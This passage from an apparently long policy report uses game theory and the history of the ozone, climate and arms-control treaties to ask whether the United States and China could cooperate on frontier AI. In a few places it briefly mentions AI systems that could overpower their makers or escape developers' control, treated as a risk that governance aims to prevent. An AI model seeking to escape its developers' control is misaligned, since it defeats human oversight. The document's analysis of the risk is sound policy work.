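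Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the same risks and benefits. An earlier section showed that one optimistic government is enough to make both race. If Washington alone is promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, as Rendall and colleagues suggest, the two governments may think they are playing different games.

Real players don't always choose the option with the best expected payoff, either. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which players chose between safe and unsafe development over many rounds. In any single round, a player scored more by choosing unsafe development, whatever the other player did, and both scored more if both were unsafe than if both were safe. But unsafe choices built up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two safe players could expect 59 points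 each, and two unsafe players 68 points each, reduced by that risk, so playing safe was better for both if the risk was above about 13 per cent. Players became less careful when they fell behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which presents a model by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a more hopeful result for moderate rivals, where a state that is behind avoids risky technology unless it catches up. The experiment suggests that this restraint may require a lot of patience.

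### How to tell which game it is

The game probably depends on the kind of AI. A better tool for finding flaws in a rival's software gives its owner an advantage and is unlikely to escape control, so competition over it looks like a prisoner's dilemma. Competition over a system that might overpower its makers looks more like a stag hunt, at least to a government that believes in the danger. The same two governments could compete over software tools and hold back from building the more dangerous systems, if inspectors could tell the two kinds of AI apart.

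Some observations would help to show which game they are playing.

| Observation | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side slows down and proves it | The rival keeps racing | The rival slows down too | The rival keeps racing |
| A government is sure that its rival complies and that nobody could catch it cheating | It cheats | It complies | It cheats, if it signed at all |
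| Someone offers a fair treaty with reliable inspections and penalties | Both sides want it | Both sides want it | Neither side wants it |

Events so far fit more than one of these games. No company slowed down in the week after Amodei's essay, although several companies' leaders had agreed with him. A prisoner's dilemma would produce that result, but so would a stag hunt in which the companies didn't trust each other. OpenAI's decision in August to slow work on Astra because of the risk of cyberattacks is slightly more informative, since it came before any promise from a rival. It suggests that some dangers are bad enough for a company to hold back alone, at least on one model and for a short time.

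Evidence about the payoffs would also help. Racing alone is worth more than the critics think if AI research speeds up and the leader's advantage in capability grows each month, but it is worth less if followers keep catching up by copying. Demonstrations that powerful models escape their developers' control would lower the value of winning, but only if both governments believed them. Researchers could test the argument about close races by checking whether developers spend less time testing a model when a competitor is just behind.

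The most direct test would be a small exchange in which each government lets the other's inspectors count the chips in one large data centre, then sees whether the other side offers more access in return. A government that cooperated and then asked for further steps would be acting as though it wanted mutual restraint. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because a government that would rather not race might still refuse inspections to protect military and commercial secrets.

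## What ozone and climate agreements achieved, and how far AI resembles them

Most game-theoretic models of an AI race have two players, whereas a treaty on the ozone layer or the climate must include nearly every country. Governments used many of the same tools in the ozone and climate treaties, but the ozone treaty succeeded and the climate treaties have so far fallen well short. The reasons for this difference help show which of those tools might work for AI.

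### Why only four countries sign

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) works out how many members a self-enforcing agreement can have when each member stays only if leaving would make it worse off.

Suppose 100 identical countries can each cut their emissions. A cut costs the country that makes it 3.5 and gives every country, including that one, a benefit of 1. No country cuts alone, because it would lose 3.5 − 1 = 2.5. But if all 100 cut, each gains 100 − 3.5 = 96.5.

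If some countries sign a treaty, they decide together whether to cut, and Barrett assumes that they keep their word. Three signatories would not cut, because each would lose 0.5 (3 − 3.5 = −0.5), but four would, because each would gain 0.5 (4 − 3.5 = 0.5).

The four countries stay because the treaty would collapse if any of them left. The remaining three would do better by giving up their cuts, so every country would get 0, and the one that left would lose 0.5. A fifth member would leave, because the treaty would survive without it. It would get 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 by staying, but 4 by leaving without making any cuts, since the other four would still find it worthwhile to keep cutting.

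A treaty with four members achieves very little. The members gain 0.5 each and the 96 outsiders gain 4 each, for a total of 386. If all 100 countries cut emissions, the total would be 9,650, so the world misses out on 96 per cent of the possible gain.

All 100 countries could instead sign and threaten to stop cutting if anyone left, but nobody would believe the threat, because the 99 that remained would still get 95.5 each by continuing to cut and nothing by stopping. Barrett finds the same limit of four signatories when the countries meet year after year and can punish each other, because they can also agree to call off a punishment that hurts them all.

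More countries sign an agreement when cutting emissions costs more, because more of them must take part to make the cuts worthwhile. But the higher cost also reduces what they can gain.

| Cost of a cut | Countries that sign | Total gain if all 100 cut | Total gain under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 9,850 | 197 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 9,650 | 386 |
| 49.5 | 50 | 5,050 | 2,525 |
| 99.5 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

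The last row is the only one in which every country signs, and there the world has almost nothing to gain. Real countries differ in size and can make partial cuts, and Barrett does not try to explain partial cooperation. But small treaties have sometimes done well. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives the example of the four-member North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty. For AI, the most encouraging result is that two countries can always sustain full cooperation in Barrett's model, because neither can expect the other to carry on alone.

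### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010, and every UN member eventually ratified the treaty. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 state around 2066.

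Ozone depletion was an easier problem than it looks. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that the harm was easy to explain, because it included skin cancer, and that scientists agreed on the causes and solutions. Industry had reasonable substitutes for the chemicals. Most countries expected the benefits of acting to exceed the costs, and some influential ones expected to gain even if they acted alone. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the American cost at about $21 billion and the benefit of acting alone at more than $1.3 trillion. This is like the cut in Barrett's example that costs less than 1, which a country would make without any treaty.

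Barrett therefore thinks the difficulty was that poorer countries had less reason to give up CFCs and that production could move to any country that stayed out of the treaty. The treaty dealt with both problems.

Members had to stop trading CFCs, and later some products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. The earlier example of 100 countries, each with a cost of 3.5, shows what such a rule can do if an outsider loses 0.1 in trade for every member and the members lose nothing. When four others have joined, a country gets 3.6 by staying out and 1.5 by joining, so it stays out. When 30 have joined, it gets 27 by staying out and 27.5 by joining, so it joins. Once there are more than 25 members, all the others want to join.

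The trade ban thus turns a prisoner's dilemma into something close to a stag hunt, in which countries join if they expect enough others to. To create that expectation, the negotiators specified that the protocol would take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it.

Poorer countries also got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay their costs, which has since provided more than $4 billion. China and India, which had stayed out, joined in 1991 and 1992. Without this money, trade measures might not have brought in the two most populous countries, because both had large home markets.

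Members can also vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind every member without new ratification. They did so several times as substitutes improved. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 members agreed to limit those as well.

### Kyoto's missing members

Shortly before the 1997 Kyoto conference, delegates at a meeting suggested using the ozone treaty as a model for a climate treaty. The Kyoto Protocol resembled the ozone treaty in several ways, but Barrett notes that it had no trade measures to deter free riders.

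In its first period, from 2008 to 2012, the Kyoto Protocol committed 35 countries to cut emissions by an average of 5 per cent from 1990 levels, according to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. China, India and other developing countries had no targets. Before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement on those terms. President Clinton signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

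Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent as a penalty. Canada was on course to miss its target by a wide margin and withdrew in December 2011. Japan and Russia stayed in but accepted no targets for the second period. Such a penalty deters very little, because a country can escape it by leaving or by refusing its next target.

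The countries that stayed bound by their Kyoto targets collectively met them, partly because industry in the former Soviet bloc collapsed after 1990. This fits Barrett's view that getting countries to join is harder than getting them to comply. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still rose by more than half between 1990 and 2012. *Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change* quotes a description of Kyoto as "a largely ineffective treaty". But Kyoto was meant to be a first step, and it helped to start the European carbon market, which outlasted it.

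### Paris and the emissions gap

The Paris Agreement solved Kyoto's membership problem by letting each country set its own goal. Countries submit a new pledge every five years, after a joint review of progress, and report on what they have done. A committee examines failures to report, but it can't punish anyone. Barrett's paper mentions an argument by the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that states often comply with treaties because they agree only to what requires little of them. Countries can easily do this under Paris because they choose their own goals.

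The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) measures the result every year. Its October 2026 summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), compares the emissions cuts in the latest pledges with those the agreement's goals require, all relative to 2025 levels.

| | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| If countries carry out their new pledges in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to keep warming below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
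| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

UNEP no longer thinks the world can avoid overshooting 1.5°C. Even on the path in the last row, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C, and people would later have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air.

Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that UNEP expects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if countries keep their latest pledges and 2.8°C under current policies. Most of the warming above the 2°C limit would therefore come from countries promising too little, since temperatures would exceed the limit by 0.6°C even if they kept their pledges, and failing to keep them would add another 0.2°C.

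Emissions might have been higher without the Paris Agreement. They grew by 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 per cent a year after that, and in 2025 they were roughly level at 58.4 billion tonnes. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion. According to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025), UNEP credits the agreement with a key role in lowering temperature projections and encouraging renewable energy.

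It is hard to say how much of the slowdown is due to the Paris Agreement, because solar and wind power also spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted. Government support helped make them cheap, and in some places a country now saves money by replacing coal. Cheap technology changes countries' incentives more reliably than a pledge does, since a country that saves money by cutting emissions has no reason to free ride.

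### The American withdrawals

The United States is the second-largest emitter and has emitted more than any other country over time. It left the Paris Agreement under President Trump, rejoined in February 2021, and left again on 27 January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The United States Exits Paris Agreement* lists Iran and Libya among the few other countries outside the agreement.

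The World Resources Institute's *STATEMENT* (2026) reports that on 7 January 2026 Trump ordered US withdrawal from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the 1992 framework convention and the IPCC. The official notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), gives 27 February 2027 as the date the US leaves the convention.

Cooperation among the other countries has not collapsed. In UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026), the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, responded that all other nations were "stepping forward together". He has a professional interest in saying so, but the estimates partly support him. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimated that the American exit from the Paris Agreement would add about 0.1°C to projected warming. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* reported in November 2025 that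 lower emissions elsewhere would probably outweigh the recent reversals of American policy.

An agreement with voluntary goals can thus survive the departure of a very large member, partly because it requires so little of the remaining members. For AI, it is more worrying that the United States also left the convention and the scientific panel, even though neither limits anyone's emissions.

### Climate clubs

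In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" to give climate policy the deterrent that Kyoto lacked. Its members would agree on a minimum price for carbon and charge a small tariff on all imports from non-members. *Earth stewardship* describes the underlying principle as trade benefits that the members of an agreement give one another and deny to outsiders.

In his simulations, hardly any region stayed in the club without a tariff. With a tariff of a few per cent, nearly all of them joined if the carbon price was $25 a tonne, but a price of $100 was much harder to sustain. A club can therefore raise participation a good deal, but it can't make countries accept unlimited costs.

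No such club exists yet. The closest equivalent is the European Union's carbon border charge, which has applied to imports of steel, cement and a few other goods since January 2026. The charge is based on the carbon emitted in making each product, so it protects European factories from cheaper, dirtier competitors but does little to punish a country for staying out. A general tariff would probably also break existing trade rules, and a large country could retaliate. The ozone treaty avoided most of these problems because it restricted trade in one group of chemicals that countries soon no longer needed.

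*Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes financial incentives instead of trade penalties. A treaty has to give countries reasons to ratify a demanding commitment, stay in and comply. In a refunding club, members pay into a common fund and later get money back according to how much they cut their emissions. A country that cheats loses its own money, so other countries don't have to start a trade war to punish it. The scheme still depends on countries being willing to pay in.

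### What happens when nobody knows the danger point

If people know the point at which a disaster will happen, the threat of it can deter them as a penalty would. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* with 400 students in Germany, who played a game in groups of ten.

Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for a common pool, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. The students first announced how much they thought the group should contribute and how much they would contribute individually. They then made their contributions, which did not have to match what they had announced.

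When everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. Another ten groups knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all of them reached it. In a further 20 groups, the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and half of these groups were also unsure of the loss. None of the 20 collected enough chips to be sure of avoiding the loss. Sixteen were certain to suffer it, and the other four still faced at least an 80 per cent chance of it.

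The value of a single chip explains this. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine players have given 135. The tenth can reach it with 15 chips, which cost €6 and prevent a loss of €15. If the threshold could instead be anywhere between 100 and 200, an extra chip in that range reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the usual €0.05 return, but the chip costs €1. The ten players together gain €2 from it, so they would all like everyone to buy more, but no player has an incentive to do so individually.

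Uncertainty about the threshold also made people less likely to keep their pledges. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent gave at least what they had pledged, but about four in five gave less than they had pledged when it was uncertain.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), a follow-up with 500 students, Barrett and Dannenberg asked how precisely the tipping point must be known. By the same reasoning, an expensive chip is worth buying if €15 divided by the width of the range, plus €0.05, is at least €1, so the range can be at most 15.8 chips wide.

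| Where the threshold could be | Groups that made sure of avoiding disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down where the theory predicted, between a range of 10 and a range of 20. The six groups in the second row that weren't completely safe still each had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results exactly and probably come from the same groups, so they don't count as a replication.

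The players were students who played once for small sums and could not punish each other, so the success rates are not forecasts for governments. Countries have also behaved differently from the students, who promised a lot and then gave less. Most of the shortfall under the Paris Agreement comes from countries promising too little.

The experiments suggest that, for cooperation on AI, knowing precisely what would cause a catastrophe matters more than how terrible it would be. Nobody has such precise knowledge at present. Scher and colleagues would cap training at 10²⁴ calculations, but they do not claim that disaster begins there, and better algorithms keep moving the danger point. A government that goes slightly over a limit can tell itself that it has probably done no harm, so a limit on training would need its own penalties for violations.

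Early warnings of a climate tipping point could still help by narrowing the range of where it might lie, though Barrett and Dannenberg caution that the warnings may be wrong or come too late. Warning signs in AI models could have the same problems. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* also reports that groups cooperate more when a threshold is uncertain than when there is none.

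No amount of caution in one AI laboratory can make up for a reckless training run in another, which makes cooperation harder. The experiments leave this out, because the players' chips are added together and a generous player can make up for one who gives little.

### AI and climate, feature by feature

The table shows where Pichai's comparison holds for the most serious AI risks.

| Feature | Climate | Frontier AI | Easier to cooperate on |
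|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from defecting | Cheaper energy for some years | Possibly a lasting economic or military lead | Climate |
| Actors that matter | Dozens of countries | Two countries and a small number of companies, for now | AI |
| Supplies that members could withhold | Fuel, which many countries produce | Advanced chips, which a few produce | AI |
| Cost of holding back | Replacing power plants, vehicles and factories | Giving up better models while keeping existing ones | AI |
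| Speed | Decades | Months | Climate |
| Reversibility | Damage builds up slowly, and a late joiner can still help | Owners can switch off a private model, but nobody can recall a published one | Climate |
| Measurability | Tonnes of gas | Chips and electricity, but not how dangerous a model is | Climate |
| Agreement on the science | Strong | Weak | Climate |
| Military value | Small | Large | Climate |
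| Effect of one defector | Adds its own share of the warming | Could cause the whole disaster or win the race | Climate |

Some rows matter much more than others, so counting them would be misleading. The effect of a single defector is probably the most important. If one of Barrett's 100 countries stops cutting, each of the others loses 1 out of 96.5. In AI, the restraint of 99 countries may achieve very little if the hundredth builds a system that escapes control. If each country independently has a 99 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all 100 do is only 37 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for two countries.

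This makes the small number of frontier developers a much greater advantage than it would be in climate policy, but the point applies mainly to catastrophes. Harms such as fraud and biased decisions add up across countries much as emissions do, so a partial agreement can reduce them.

AI also looks more like CFCs than carbon dioxide because it has few producers. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, supported international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell the substitutes. AI companies have no similar substitute to sell, since a safer model would be one only if it earned as much as a more capable model.

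Two countries can always cooperate in Barrett's model, but they can see each other's cuts, and a country that wrongly trusts the other can stop cutting. Countries competing over AI may not be able to monitor each other or recover from misplaced trust. *Why AGI is not like climate change* argues that most such problems become stag hunts over time, in which each country does best by cooperating if the others do, because the damage becomes visible and countries have many chances to respond. It argues that this would not happen by itself with AGI. The post is too optimistic about the climate, where the damage has been visible for years and UNEP still can't tell whether global emissions have peaked. It may also be too pessimistic about AI if those who are behind keep catching up within months, since each new model would then give countries another chance to respond.

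Finke describes AI as combining a risk of human extinction, as in nuclear or biological war, with a loss of income from restraint, as in environmental policy. Chatham House, a British think tank on international affairs, thinks that neither the United States nor China will accept an enforceable agreement at present. It argues that the United States would gain little from a treaty because it can regulate its companies at home, and that China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to secret model weights. The first argument overlooks that American rules don't restrain Chinese companies. Restraining them is the main benefit the United States could get from a treaty. China's objection to inspections is a serious obstacle to any agreement about what models can do, but less so to one based on counting chips.

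The climate treaties are a discouraging precedent for acting quickly. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but it took effect only in 2005 and its first targets began in 2008. A country leaving the Paris Agreement has to wait a year after giving notice, which is longer than the average American lead in AI. The Montreal Protocol was faster, following its framework convention by two years, but several generations of AI models would appear in that time.

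Atmospheric measurements also helped enforce the ozone agreement. In 2018 scientists used them to show that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, although no government had reported a violation. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities acted. A secret AI training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere, although a large one uses a lot of power.

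Chatham House also doubts that governments can agree without a shared assessment of the risks, which they lack for AI. The history of the ozone agreements supports this view, since scientific agreement came before strong limits. Climate negotiations show that agreement on the science isn't enough when cuts are expensive and free riding is easy.

Limiting AI would do less economic harm than people often assume. Fossil fuels run most of the world economy, and a country can't give them up without replacing a great deal of equipment. AI is still a small part of the economy, as Chatham House points out, and a limit on new frontier models would leave people with the ones they already use. Most of the loss would be in future products and the money investors have already spent. That loss will grow as more businesses depend on regular improvements, so delaying an agreement makes it more expensive.

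### Which parts of the climate model could work for AI

**A scientific panel** is the feature of the ozone and climate agreements best suited to AI, and governments have already begun to copy it with the UN's panel on AI. The threshold experiments suggest that such a panel could try to establish which capabilities make a catastrophe likely and how close current models are to them, which is a more specific task than a general survey of risks. Even a good panel may not reduce the uncertainty enough to change what governments do, and it can't try without access to unreleased models. The United States has left the IPCC and could also stop cooperating with an AI panel, which would lose more because most of the leading developers are in the United States.

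A framework convention could work if governments used it to prepare for a later protocol. Chatham House expects serious AI rules to emerge only in response to a crisis, when doing nothing is worse than coordinating. A convention could have the meetings, contacts and reporting rules ready by then, so that a protocol could follow in months. Montreal's voting rule would also be worth copying, because a limit on computing power would need updating every time algorithms improve. But China and the United States might refuse to let other countries outvote them on anything so important.

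National pledges can spread AI safety testing and incident reporting, because each country that does more makes the world somewhat safer even if others lag behind. They are a poor way to limit the most dangerous systems. Under the Paris Agreement, most countries could promise too little and still slow warming a bit, but an AI limit that the leading developers set too high or ignored might achieve nothing.

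Of the measures in the ozone and climate agreements, the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions would be the most useful for AI policy to borrow. Countries that make advanced chips and the machines to produce them could sell only to countries that accept inspections. Most countries can't make such chips themselves, so they would have a strong reason to join. The current American chip export controls differ because China can't get them lifted by accepting limits on AI.

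The Montreal Protocol's fund is worth copying in an AI agreement, along with its trade rules. Chatham House observes that many developing countries care more about access to chips and data than about rules of their own. China and India's experience with the ozone treaty suggests that such countries will join if somebody pays, and an AI agreement could offer them help with AI in return for joining.

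Trade measures would be much weaker against the two leading countries, China and the United States. China already trains some models on its own chips, and losing foreign ones will hurt it less as its industry improves. The United States depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, but Taiwan and the Netherlands rely on American protection and are unlikely to cut it off, so a threat to do so would probably have little effect. Trade rules could therefore extend an agreement between the two countries to the rest of the world, but they would first need their own reasons to make one.

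## What arms-control treaties achieved

Weapons treaties are the best evidence of whether rivals like the United States and China ever limit themselves. Since 1945, governments have agreed several times to limit weapons that both sides wanted, and have mostly kept to those limits for years. They have also signed treaties that one side secretly broke.

As with climate pledges, governments might sign weapons treaties only when the limits require them to give up very little. If every weapons treaty were like this, the treaties would be a poor guide to AI, where holding back could mean giving up much more. Judging a treaty therefore requires estimating what its members would have done without it.

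### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for nuclear technology to the United Nations. An international body would control the raw materials for atomic bombs and have a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. Its inspectors could enter any country, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, which had about nine bombs, would give them up once the system was running.

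In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union, which had no atomic bombs, wanted the Americans to destroy theirs first and discuss inspections later. A UN commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan was never carried out. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb less than three years later. By the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation.

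*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works attribute the failure of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, to early Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its research while the Americans kept the knowledge of how to build a bomb. An American proposal to freeze AI while the United States is ahead would give China the same reason to refuse. But fairer terms might not have been enough in 1946, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb.

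### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five countries that had already tested a nuclear bomb keep their weapons. Other members promised not to acquire any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material, in return for help with civilian nuclear power.

Each country reports how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors check the report by counting, weighing and sampling the material. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that the agency tries to visit often enough to notice a theft before anyone could finish a bomb. Visits are usually one, three or twelve months apart, depending on the material. The agency assumes that a bomb takes 8 kilograms of plutonium, and it aims for at least a 90 per cent chance of noticing if that much goes missing. Its inspections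 cost about $150 million in 2022.

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that only North Korea has left the treaty, and that no country has built a bomb while under its inspections.

Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon in secret. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at first checked only the sites that a country had declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to them. Other governments discovered how advanced the programme was only after defeating Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. They then negotiated an additional protocol that lets inspectors ask for access to undeclared sites, often at 24 hours' notice. Baker knows of no country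 that has tried to run a secret plant for making bomb fuel under the protocol, but few have tested whether inspectors would catch them. The IAEA also relies on tips from national spy services to know where to look. In 2021 it was still checking for undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 countries with such protocols.

The treaty's share of the gap between Kennedy's forecast and the outcome is hard to determine. India, Pakistan and Israel wanted the bomb and never joined, so the members were partly countries that didn't want it anyway. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 statistical studies that reached different conclusions for this sort of reason. But seven countries, by one count that Baker cites, pursued nuclear weapons while they were members, and only North Korea has succeeded. Those seven, at least, would not have chosen restraint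 without the treaty.

The treaty is weaker evidence about whether rivals will limit themselves, because the United States and the Soviet Union mainly used it to limit other countries. The closest equivalent in AI would be a deal in which the American and Chinese governments kept their own frontier models and tried to stop everyone else from building any.

### Missile treaties from 1972 to 2026

The two superpowers did limit their own weapons in a series of treaties on missiles and warheads.

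| Treaty | Main limit | Means of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Existing number of long-range missile launchers; 200 missile interceptors each, later 100 | Satellites and spies | Both sides put more warheads on each missile; the US left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| INF, 1987 | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections, and monitors at a few factories | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles; the US left in 2019 |
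| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads each, under the treaty's counting rules | Inspections and exchanges of data | Both sides met the limit by 2001 |
| SORT, 2002 | 2,200 deployed warheads each | None of its own | Both sides made the cuts |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads each | Inspections and exchanges of data | Inspections ended early; the treaty expired in February 2026 |

The SORT treaty closely fits the objection that states agree to limits that require little sacrifice. American intelligence agencies were not sure they could verify Russia's compliance, but they expected Russia to comply because it couldn't afford to maintain its old arsenal. The limit also officially applied for only one day. Baker quotes the arms-control expert Jeffrey Lewis, who called the treaty "domestic political theater".

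The INF Treaty required substantial concessions from the Soviet Union, which gave up 1,846 missiles, more than twice as many as the United States, including some of its newest. Both countries also let the other's inspectors into military sites, which Soviet leaders had refused for decades. But each kept long-range missiles that could hit the same targets, so neither gave up its ability to destroy the other. Twenty-six years after the treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of developing a banned missile. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate because it detected the missile, though detection did not save the treaty.

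The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from 70,000 to roughly 12,000, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative says the treaties facilitated the reductions. The end of the Cold War also contributed, and in 1991 the US and Soviet presidents withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty.

New START shows that an arms-control agreement can continue, at least for a while, after inspections stop. Russia stopped allowing inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that Russia and the United States both said they would still keep to the treaty's limits. Without inspectors, the United States could no longer be certain that Russia was doing so. A US government report for 2024, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*,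 found that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit and may have slightly exceeded it for part of the year.

In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to observe New START's limits for another year without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement, as Good Authority reported. An American official, Thomas DiNanno, said a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to RFE/RL. The New Arab's *New START treaty expires, removing constraints on Russia and US nuclear arms* (2026) reports that Trump wanted to include China, which refused because it has only a fraction of the other two countries' warheads.

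Rivals don't need the same goals to sign the same treaty. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, shows that supporters of the ABM Treaty used it to pursue disarmament, stability and military advantage together. War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, similarly finds that governments have achieved arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones. Both findings count against Trachtenberg (2025), *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, which argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order while China and Russia want to overturn it. Trachtenberg is more convincing about how long such treaties last, since a government that signed for advantage will leave when the advantage is gone.

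### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 now has 187 members but no inspectors. The United States gave up little by joining, because President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed it and then set up Biopreparat, a secret programme that ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed over 50,000 people. It produced large amounts of anthrax and smallpox and prepared some germs for delivery by long-range missiles. Western governments learned how big the programme was only when two of its scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992.

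Wasil and colleagues conclude that an agreement needs strong verification, but even inspectors might have missed much of Biopreparat. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections, partly because a country could still hide work at undeclared sites. American officials also worried about companies' trade secrets. Germs are easy to hide and many legitimate laboratories work with them, so even honest countries have a lot to lose from thorough inspections. Still, a treaty that gave inspectors wide access would have offered a better chance of detecting Biopreparat's 50,000 people than one with no inspectors.

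The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has inspectors who visit chemical plants and watch members destroy their weapons. If a member suspects another of cheating, it can ask for an inspection at as little as 12 hours' notice, and the accused country can't refuse. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, most of them Russian or American, and destroyed the last of these in July 2023.

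That result is impressive, but it does not prove that inspections were responsible. By the 1990s the Cold War was over, and poison gas was of limited use against soldiers with masks. The United States spent tens of billions of dollars destroying its stocks but gave up little military power. Syria's government found gas useful against its own people, and kept using it after joining the treaty in 2013. The inspectors' organisation suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, and Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the UN Security Council.

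An AI treaty that relied on the Security Council to punish violations would be even harder to enforce, because the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

### Why arms control is rare

Rivals waste enormous sums on arms races that a treaty could prevent, yet they sign few such treaties. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because inspectors checking whether a state is complying may also learn how to attack it. The usual explanation, that each side expects the other to cheat, is incomplete in this account because a state that wants to prove its honesty could let inspectors in. Inspections have to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

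In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches. In each period, secret arming costs k and has a chance a of success, which would bring a gain of G. If it does not succeed, the other state still detects the attempt with probability t. A deal saves the two states V in total, compared with an arms race or a war, and the watching state can offer up to that amount as a reward for honesty. It withdraws the reward if it detects cheating or if the arming succeeds, which it would notice. If future gains count almost as much as present ones, the deal deters cheating when

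(a + (1 − a)t)V ≥ aG − k.

The left side is the cheating state's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. For example, if V is 10, G is 40, k is 1 and secret arming has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the watching state needs to detect at least 22 per cent of attempts. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, this rises to about 63 per cent.

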